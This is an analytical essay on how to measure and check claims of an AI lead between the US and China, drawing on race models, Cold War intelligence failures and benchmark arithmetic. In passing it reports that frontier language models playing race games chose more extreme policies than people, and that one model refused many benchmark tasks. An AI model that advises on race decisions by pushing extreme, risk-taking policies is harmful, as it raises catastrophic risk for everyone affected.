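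The two results are compatible because they apply to different kinds of race. In a race where each team makes a single choice, learning that a rival is close only adds to the temptation to cut corners. If the race continues, a firm that can watch its rival can also punish it for speeding up. The present contest between AI developers seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, but a lab that expected its next model to decide the race would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' case.

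Monitoring a rival can also backfire in a continuing race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection at first makes things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster detection makes it possible again for them to stop together. In this model, beliefs about a rival's intentions matter more than beliefs about who is ahead.

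### A metric that is wrong in one direction

A team in these models may not know the gap, but it is aware of its uncertainty and weighs the possibilities correctly. Someone who trusts a biased metric, by contrast, is confident in a wrong estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that overestimating a rival can lead to too much racing, but neither their model nor Armstrong and colleagues' includes mistaken beliefs.

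The following example, which goes beyond both papers, assumes that the highest score always wins and that enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is twice the gap, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower's safety is half the leader's. Team A is actually ahead by 0.5. Each team chooses its safety level as if everyone shared its belief about the gap.

| What the teams believe | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
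|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A leads by 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A | 0% |
| A thinks it is 0.1 behind, B knows the truth | 0.1 | 0.5 | A | 90% |
| B thinks it is only 0.1 behind, A knows the truth | 1.0 | 0.1 | B | 90% |
| Each trusts a metric that puts it 0.1 ahead | 0.2 | 0.2 | A | 80% |
| Each trusts a metric that puts it 0.5 ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | A | 0% |

A leader that wrongly thinks it is behind wins a race it would have won anyway, but with a dangerous system. A follower that wrongly thinks it is close can beat a careful leader by taking risks the leader didn't expect, even if the leader measured its own lead correctly.

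Two teams that trust different metrics can each believe they lead. In this model, that is dangerous only if they also believe the race is close, whether or not they are right about who is ahead. The exact percentages mean little, since they depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that safety and capability trade off one for one.

Overestimating a lead can also raise the risk. If A's real lead were 0.3, accurate beliefs would produce a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent risk. If A thought its lead was 0.5 while B knew the truth, A would choose complete safety and B would choose a safety level of 0.3. B would win, with a 70 percent risk.

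Another difference between a noisy metric and a biased one is that averaging more readings reduces only the noisy metric's error. Suppose A's lead is 0.5 again, and a noisy metric shows 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If A acts on a single reading, the risk is either 80 percent or zero, and 40 percent on average. If A averages many readings, its estimate gets close to 0.5 and the risk nearly disappears. If the metric instead always shows 0.1, the risk stays at 80 percent however many readings A takes, and their agreement will probably make A more confident in the wrong estimate.

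Arena and CAISI disagree about the size of the American lead, and this affects safety if labs on either side use one of the two measures to decide how long to test a model before release.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online as rival companies in a race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units.

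A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe in five of nine rounds in the 90 percent group had a 50 percent chance of a setback.

Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players behaved the same when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a test of their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis afterwards, which is weaker evidence because researchers can look for many patterns and report the ones they find.

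The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The effect of position was less clear than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But after a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, if anything. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected in a game where Unsafe is faster.

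The experiment gives some support to the idea that a lead makes careful players more careful, but little to the idea that it makes reckless players careful. It doesn't test the effect of mistaken beliefs, because players could see exactly where both companies stood. Showing some pairs a distorted scoreboard would test that directly. The experiment also differs from the race models in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a disaster in the models hurt everyone.

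Companies may also ask AI models for advice on such decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models playing the same kind of race followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Does a clear lead leave room for caution?

The best argument for measuring the lead well is that a large, known lead lets the leader be careful without losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can choose complete safety and still win if its lead is at least as large as e, the level of enmity between the teams. The follower also has less reason to take risks when it knows it can't catch up.

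In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Compute will count for more as AI does more of the research, so the United States could slow down now and still expect to stay ahead. A government that looked only at the lag in months would think it had much less room to slow down. Parrack notes that the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its compute and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

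A clear lead doesn't make every follower careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A state that thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster has little to lose by gambling. Telling such a state exactly how far behind it is might make it more dangerous.

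The leading country may also fail to use its margin for caution. The closest rival of a leading American lab is usually another American lab, as with Anthropic and OpenAI. If labs respond to the gap with their nearest rival, they have almost no room for caution, however large the American lead is. Parrack's argument therefore works only if someone, presumably the government, makes the companies slow down together.

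Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three equal labs. When the labs compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a published scenario, so the model can't confirm them. It shows that the prize for arriving first can explain most of the hurry, and in Gan's calculations, safety audits without a limit on speed would not remove it. Because the three labs are equal, the model provides little evidence about races in which one lab has a large lead.

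In other models, leaders keep racing for different reasons. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a lead never pauses if safety research is too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much profit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race to artificial general intelligence even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a side that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to arrive first. A leader in that position would try to keep its lead rather than use it to slow down for safety.

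*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Both points fit the race models, since a leader has the most room to slow down and gains the most if a slowdown preserves the existing order.

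*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more optimistic, and argues that self-interest could lead both a frontrunner and a laggard to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Records of past releases could help settle whether leaders use their margin for safety. If they do, a lab would test its models for longer before release when its lead over the nearest rival is wide than when it is narrow. To check this, researchers would need to know when labs finished training their models, but most labs don't publish those dates.

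## What have governments done on a mistaken or disputed lead?

Twice in the 1950s, American officials and politicians wrongly came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in nuclear bombers and then in nuclear missiles. The CIA has since declassified many of its estimates, so historians can compare the forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union built and with how the United States responded. Governments have not released the equivalent papers on AI, so for 2025 and 2026 we can see which measures of the lead people cited, but seldom how those measures affected decisions.

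### The bomber gap

At a 1955 air show near Moscow, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers, probably all that existed, past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they saw at least 20, and adding a standard allowance for aircraft out of service raised the estimate to as many as 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

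In 1954 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 it expected 400 Bisons, which were jets, and 300 Bears, which had propellers. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons. Garthoff finds in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that it never had more than 150 heavy bombers in service, plus about 50 used as tankers.

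The 1956 estimate's drafters admitted that they lacked the evidence to forecast with confidence. They relied instead on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, says in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet bomber factories and worked out how many aircraft would fit.

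The American government at first sped up production of its own B-52 bomber, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons. According to an account from the Cande Museum, these photographs allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. This is about the strongest evidence on record that a measurement changed a decision. But the White House had to keep the photographs secret, so the argument in Congress went on.

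Kaplan describes how analysts who had expected 500 Soviet bombers were not reassured when they found fewer. They concluded that the Soviets must be putting their effort into missiles instead, and then forecast 500 missiles.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. They lowered the forecast over the next three years, as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) recounts, but still expected 140 to 200 at the time of the November 1960 presidential election. The agencies disagreed, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records their separate forecasts. A new joint estimate in September 1961, reprinted in the State Department's *Strength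 and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure sharply after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (as of September) |
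| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. The supposed gap came from comparing how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with how many the United States planned to build. The Defense Department didn't start giving Congress estimates of what the Soviets would probably build until January 1960.

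Even a correct count of ICBMs would have been a poor measure of nuclear strength. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Missiles carried only a few of the warheads on either side. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called counting ICBMs a "meaningless drill in arithmetic", because deterrence depended on having a force that would survive an attack.

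The Air Force gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, which supported the case for buying more American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest, but even these were 12 times too high. This pattern suggests that budgets influenced the forecasts, but it doesn't show bad faith. McNamara thought the Air Force had honestly misread thin evidence.

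John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials withheld the facts from Kennedy until he took office, but adds that there was no proof the gap was a myth until late 1961. On a tape from his presidency, Kennedy jokes that he had helped spread the myth.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained as well. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. According to the historian John Prados, a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the estimates, so Khrushchev could check whether Americans believed him.

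### What the United States built

Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles on land would be enough. After the launch, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, along with new spending on science and student aid, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos, 656 Polaris launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, McNamara said in his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967).

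It is less clear how much of this the missile gap caused. The CIA's history concludes that the agency's estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis to the burst of Soviet tests and launches and to public comparisons of Soviet forecasts with American plans. Eisenhower's government was already developing Minuteman and Polaris. McNamara's stated reasons for preferring missiles included their speed and the lack of any defence against them, neither of which depended on the number of Soviet missiles.

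McNamara says he knew within a month of taking office that any missile gap favoured the United States, and he settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after that. The Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, had asked for 10,000, and members of Congress also wanted a large force. The mistaken estimates probably hurried the early spending and helped Kennedy's campaign, but the record doesn't show that accurate ones would have led to a much smaller force.

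### DeepSeek R1 and the chip rules

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the cost of training caused more alarm than any other number. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek's figure left out experiments, staff and chip purchases, so comparing it with American companies' total budgets was a mistake similar to comparing possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones.

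American companies used the same model to argue for different government policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, about what one would expect from the usual fall in costs, and argued for stronger export controls on chips. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Much like the Air Force, both companies knew the technology well and would benefit from the policies they proposed.

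The government changed its chip rules three times that year. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling its export-compliant H20 chip to China. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the faster H200. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the July decision by saying that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. His argument is about market share, and measuring whose models are better can't settle it.

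The gap between the two countries' best models widened on Epoch's capabilities index that year, but too slowly to explain a ban and its reversal three months later. R1 clearly changed the debate about export controls, but there is little sign that any measure of the model gap determined the rules.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek found its models weaker and less secure than American ones. In September 2025 Lutnick cited it as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But bureaus of his own department had barred DeepSeek from their devices in March, six months before the results existed, so the evaluation can't have caused that decision, though it may have helped to justify it.

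### Kimi K3 and the September summit

When Washington introduced its chip controls in October 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. Chow wrote in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released a new model, that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) Based on one ranking for front-end coding, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that K3 had "all but erased" the lead.

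K3 was weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, months behind on Epoch's and far behind in the hacking tests, so an official could have cited whichever result suited the argument.

Chow reports that Washington faced three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Answering each question requires a different measurement.

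Restricting an American model can give defenders extra time only until open-weight models match its dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Rules on access and release therefore depend on how soon that will happen, which a general capability index can't show.

Restrictions on Chinese models depend more on what those models can do than on how far they trail. K3 never completed the most serious kind of attack in the joint tests, which weakens the case for restricting it as a hacking tool. That result doesn't affect the separate argument for restrictions that American companies shouldn't depend on Chinese suppliers. Adoption abroad depends largely on price, language and whether customers can run a model on their own machines, so officials can learn very little about it from a lag measured in months.

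Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Even so, the White House accused Moonshot that same month of copying an American model. The accusation concerns how K3 became good and doesn't establish how good it was.

Chinese claims of near parity have often come through the press and relied on American numbers. The October article in the state-run China Daily, for example, used percentages from Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence. Such figures support the argument that export controls have failed. But if Beijing wants Washington to relax the controls, it might prefer to look weaker, since a close rival gives Americans a reason to tighten them. Whereas Khrushchev had a clear motive to exaggerate, Beijing has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its position, so we can't easily tell in which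 direction to correct its claims.

On September 15, ahead of President Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington later that month, the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". A narrow gap gives an American negotiator a reason to agree to limits on both sides, because the United States might soon be behind. It also gives the negotiator a reason to refuse, because the United States could lose its lead during even a short pause. Knowing the size of the gap is therefore not enough to predict which argument will win.

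The gap was also unstable. By mid-September, K3 had fallen so far on the Artificial Analysis index that a briefing written in July for the summit would have been out of date by the time Xi was due to arrive.

### When is it prudent to assume the worst?

Officials who acted on the high missile forecasts had a serious defence. As Garthoff summarises it, underestimating the worst threat could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. Kennedy said that if the country had to err, it should "err on the side of security". McNamara still defended planning for a "worst plausible case" in 1967, long after the missile gap had been shown not to exist.

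Suppose extra missiles cost 1 unit, and being caught without them would do 50 units of damage. Buying them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above 2 percent. In 1958 nobody could honestly have put the chance below that. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, explained in a draft briefing that analysts knew a good deal about how the Soviet missile performed but had only fragmentary evidence about how many existed. They would have preferred to give no number, but felt they had no choice because the threat was so serious.

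The defence gets weaker as evidence comes in. Between 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long time. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly took this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile was finished and the Soviets were deploying it. If both tests and a lack of tests count as evidence of a large force, almost nothing can lower the estimate. British analysts worked from much the same raw evidence and came closer to the truth about ICBMs, so American assumptions were part of the problem. Even after the satellite photographs, the Air Force forecast 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, at least twice the joint estimate.

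Garthoff points out the larger weakness, which is that American analysts treated Soviet forces as a given when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to what the United States did. The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, says the leaders feared an American attack and bluffed because they knew they were behind. If American missiles led the Soviets to build more, and the extra danger did the United States 3 units of harm, the insurance in the example would cost 4 units instead of 1. To be worth buying, the chance of needing it would have to be above 8 percent, not 2.

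The Soviet force grew from 209 launchers in the mid-1960s to about 1,450 in 1971. Nobody has shown how much of this growth was a response to the American build-up, since the Soviet Union had planned a second generation of missiles as early as 1958.

Planning for a pessimistic case worked better later than it had in 1957. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reports that the Soviets were deploying ICBMs faster than the previous year's forecast, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its plans. By then the United States could count launchers accurately by satellite, so its pessimistic case was modestly above a good estimate, whereas in 1957 it had been a guess.

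Some responses to the missile gap also made sense regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had. Submarines that could survive a surprise attack would have been useful against four missiles or 400, and so would the satellites that settled how many there were. Building as many missiles as the Soviets were forecast to have made sense only if the forecast was right.

Assuming the worst about a rival is harder to defend in AI than it was with Soviet missiles. Chinese progress is less hidden, because anyone can download and test many of the models, although outsiders still can't see unreleased models or chips rented abroad. More importantly, overestimating a rival may do much more harm than wasting money. A government that wrongly believes China is weeks behind may let its own companies shorten their safety tests, and in the simplest race models a leader who thinks the race is closer than it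 is raises the risk of disaster. Overestimating and underestimating a rival could then both be catastrophic, so there is no longer a case for leaning towards the pessimistic estimate. The case still holds for measures such as better testing of Chinese models, where a mistake would waste little more than money.

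## How can a claim that someone leads in AI be checked?

In October 2026 China Daily reported that China's best AI models trailed their American rivals by around 3 percent, the smallest gap on record. A reader can check a claim like this by asking nine questions. Kitchen wants analysts in any field of national power to ask four of them, which cover the link to the capacity, the form of advantage, the statistic and the data. The other five are needed because the claim is about AI.

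1. What decision is the claim meant to inform?
2. Where does the number come from, what is its date, and which model versions does it compare?
3. What links the measure to the capacity that matters for the decision?
4. Does advantage in this field depend on rank, on the size of the gap, or on how concentrated the capability is?
5. Which statistic fits, and how large is the gap in odds or in months?
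6. Are the data good?
7. Does the answer survive a change of tests and weights?
8. Which unreleased models does the comparison leave out?
9. Who gains if people believe the claim?

### Where the 3 percent comes from

China Daily attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. A Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), gives the scores behind it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, which grades models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. The highest score, from an Anthropic model, was 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 percent of the highest score.

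The 3 percent figure apparently continues a series that stood at 6 percent in June. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* also credits Bloomberg Intelligence, cites LiveBench's ranking and gives the same 9 percent for May. The 3 percent is close to Stanford's 2.7 percent only by coincidence.

Bloomberg published its story on October 5 and China Daily followed on October 9. The comparison was already out of date by the end of November, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. A single release can also change the series a lot. If the best American score had also been 83.4 in June, a 6 percent gap would have put the best Chinese model at 78.4. V4.1 Flash would then have halved the gap by scoring 2.7 points more.

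### What the score can tell an investor or an official

Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors, and its analyst Robert Lea used the figure to argue that Chinese companies would win more of the market. An American official might read the same figure as evidence about chip export controls.

For an investor, how well a model answers is a fairly good guide to how much it will be used, because customers want good answers. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to October 7, with about 85 trillion tokens. Use is a much weaker guide to profit. Lea warned that rankings change and that companies may struggle to make money whatever their rank, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). China has more than 1,100 large language models competing for low-margin business, and Lea thought its AI industry might not turn a profit until 2030.

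LiveBench scores are weak evidence for the official's claim. Chip controls limit how many model copies and experiments Chinese labs can run, which LiveBench doesn't measure. The benchmark also can't show how Chinese models would have scored without the controls.

Advantages also differ in how concentrated they are. Kitchen describes a capability as concentrated when one or a few actors can apply far more of it than the rest, as the United States can with more military aircraft than the next five countries combined. At the top of LiveBench's ranking, by contrast, six models scored within 2.3 points of one another. A company choosing a model for everyday work therefore has several near substitutes, and it matters little to the company that V4.1 Flash ranks sixth.

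An official worried about dependence on one country would look further down LiveBench's ranking. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so a 3 percent gap between the two best models doesn't show how much deeper the American field is.

### Odds, months and margins of error

LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a percentage gap between them is less arbitrary than one in Elo points, but it still understates the difference between strong models. If the scores are success rates, the Anthropic model failed 16.6 percent of the time and V4.1 Flash failed 18.9 percent of the time, or 14 percent more often. The Anthropic model's odds of success were about 1.2 times those of V4.1 Flash.

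That ratio is probably too low for hard tasks. If both models solved all of the easiest 75 percent of tasks, the Anthropic model would solve 34 percent of the rest and V4.1 Flash 24 percent, and the ratio of their odds would be nearly 1.6.

Percentage gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100, even when the stronger model's odds advantage stays the same. Comparing odds still shows that Chinese models have caught up considerably on this test since early 2026. If the best American model scored 75 then, a 15 percent gap would have put the best Chinese model at about 64, and the American model's odds of success would have been 1.7 times as high. By October, that ratio would have fallen to 1.2.

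To convert the gap into a time lag, a checker needs to know when an American model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench. The 3 percent gap alone is consistent with a wide range of lags. If the best American score had been rising by two points a month, the 2.3-point gap would be a lag of about five weeks. At half a point a month, it would be between four and five months. Both lags would be shorter than the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023, but Epoch uses a different scale.

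The size of the test also matters. With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, which is more than the 2.3-point gap. The true margin would be smaller, because both models answered the same questions and probably failed many of the same ones. Still, an analyst should be wary of treating the gap as a firm lead.

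An evaluator's set-up can make a bigger difference than that. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports two independent results for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI, a testing company, measured 54.7 percent with its own harness, and Artificial Analysis measured 78.7 percent with an open-source one. This 24-point difference is ten times the gap China Daily reported. Tests of short questions leave less room for such differences, but a checker should still confirm that the same evaluator ran both models in the same way.

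Kitchen also warns against working backwards from whatever data are available. LiveBench publishes scores for almost every important model, so it's easy to build a monthly series from them, but LiveBench may still be the wrong test for an official's question.

### The same comparison on other tests

The same division that produced the 3 percent gives very different gaps on other tests. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the overall scores from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The table sets them beside the LiveBench scores and Artificial Analysis' late-October index. Its last column treats every score as a success rate, which is only a rough approximation for an index.

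| Test | Chinese model | American score | Gap as a share of American score | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, early October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 83.4 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, late October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 58 | 21% | 1.6 |
| Hacking assessment, July | Kimi K3, 32.2 | 76.2 (average of top models) | 58% | 6.7 |

The rows show that 3 percent is near the low end of what a careful person could have reported in 2026. They compare different models on different dates, so they don't show how V4.1 Flash would do at hacking. The choice of test can even change which model represents China, since Artificial Analysis placed some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above DeepSeek's.

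Two measures from the same company can support different conclusions about the same model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. A headline writer could claim that China has nearly caught up, or that it hasn't, depending on which figure they chose.

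A thorough checker would also recompute LiveBench's total from its category scores with different weights, a small version of the sensitivity analysis that makers of composite indices use. If V4.1 Flash stayed within two or three points of the leader under most weightings, the claim would be much stronger.

### Missing models and interested sources

Public rankings can understate what the best American models can do. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in June that Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for the public. When a request looks dangerous, the safeguards can pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8 percent of Artificial Analysis' test tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and nearly all of Vals AI's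 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Even a few refusals would matter when the gap is 2.3 points. If the Anthropic model had refused 2 percent of LiveBench's questions, and would otherwise have answered them at its usual rate, its score without safeguards would have been 85.1. The gap would then be nearly 5 percent. A customer should use the lower score, because the customer gets the model with its safeguards. A government asking what American labs can do should use the higher score and account for anything the labs haven't released. It should do the same for Chinese labs.

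The state-run China Daily has a motive to report a small gap. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that China has reasons to look as if it might block chip imports, partly to persuade Washington that it doesn't need American chips. But an American company with no obvious stake in which country wins did the arithmetic behind the 3 percent, and anyone can repeat it. The wording of the coverage is more suspect than the number. In retelling Lea's warning about American regulation, 观察者网 calls the accusations of distillation groundless, which is probably the site's own judgement.

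American sources have interests as well. CAISI reported in May that the gap between the United States and China was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably had its own political agenda and that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. In Bloomberg's series, the gap narrowed over the same months. When sources disagree about even the direction of change, a reader should note which test produced each trend.

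### What the figure supports

A version of the claim that would pass these checks is that, in early October 2026, the best Chinese model on LiveBench ranked sixth, 2.3 points behind the best American one, and that the gap had narrowed a good deal since the start of the year. This version is useful to a company that wants a capable model for general questions, and it is fair evidence for Lea's forecast that Chinese companies will gain customers as long as regulators don't shut them out.

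The figure doesn't support the broader claim that China is 3 percent behind in AI. It leaves out hacking ability, compute and unreleased models, and doesn't by itself show how many months behind Chinese labs are. It is also a poor basis for forecasting when they will catch up. The gap fell by about one percentage point a month between June and September, a pace that would close it around the end of the year, but when scaling01 extended the two countries' trends on Epoch's index, they did not cross.

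### One number, several measures or net assessment

A single number is quick to read and easy to compare with last month's. It is also precise enough that anyone can catch its errors, as the check on LiveBench shows. But it depends on someone's choice of tests, weights and question, and readers seldom see those choices. Kitchen adds that a ranking can give officials false confidence.

Reporting several measures separately avoids having to weight them arbitrarily. TIME's article on the US-China rivalry does this with a series of graphs, so a reader can see that China trains more top researchers without having to weigh that against American chips. An official interested in one of these subjects can go straight to it.

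But readers still want to know who is ahead, and many will combine the graphs using their own weights. Others will quote only the graph that suits them. Kitchen thinks dashboards, which present many indicators on one screen, can mislead even with disclaimers, because users lose sight of the context that gives each indicator its meaning. A set of measures also shows little about how one affects another, such as whether a lead in chips will make up for a shortage of researchers.

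Net assessment studies particular contests between rivals and doesn't add the results into a total. Kitchen says analysts do many separate studies over a long period to understand how each part of a competition works and how it might change. They often use simulations, such as war games, or red-teaming, in which a group plays the opponent. These exercises can show how a rival would respond to a move, which counting resources can't show. Kitchen argues that decision-makers often know their own position well enough but misjudge what they can do with it.

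In a net assessment of AI, analysts might ask whether criminals with open-weight models could break into hospitals faster than hospitals could repair their software. Suppose the best closed models can find a kind of software flaw in January and open-weight models can find it in June. If a typical hospital takes eight months to install a fix, the five-month lead runs out while most hospitals are still exposed. Cutting the repair time to three months would protect them even if the lead shrank to four. Based on this assessment, a health minister should spend money on faster repairs, and wouldn't need to know who leads in AI to decide that.

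Studies like this take months and need people who understand both sides. Two teams could reach different conclusions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was right because there is no score to recompute. The choice of contests is also a judgement. The hospital study wouldn't help a trade official, and an agency that wants a bigger budget can study the contests it expects to lose.

One objection to detailed study is that officials need a short answer. A minister with ten minutes before a meeting can't read many studies, and if careful analysts give no answer, the minister will take a number from someone else. Kitchen partly concedes this, writing that power analysis should open up conversations about long-term strategy more than settle immediate policy questions. Kitchen also says the approaches can work together, since studying a field first helps analysts decide which data to collect.

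A short answer can still be a good one. In January 2026 President Trump said the United States led China in AI "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported that experts put the lead at a few months, which is just as brief and much easier to check. An answer can be more useful still if it addresses one decision. "For routine office work, Chinese models are close enough that price should decide" would fit in any briefing, and so would "the best Chinese model we tested in July was far behind at hacking". A minister who wants an answer like that has to tell the analysts what the decision is before asking who leads.
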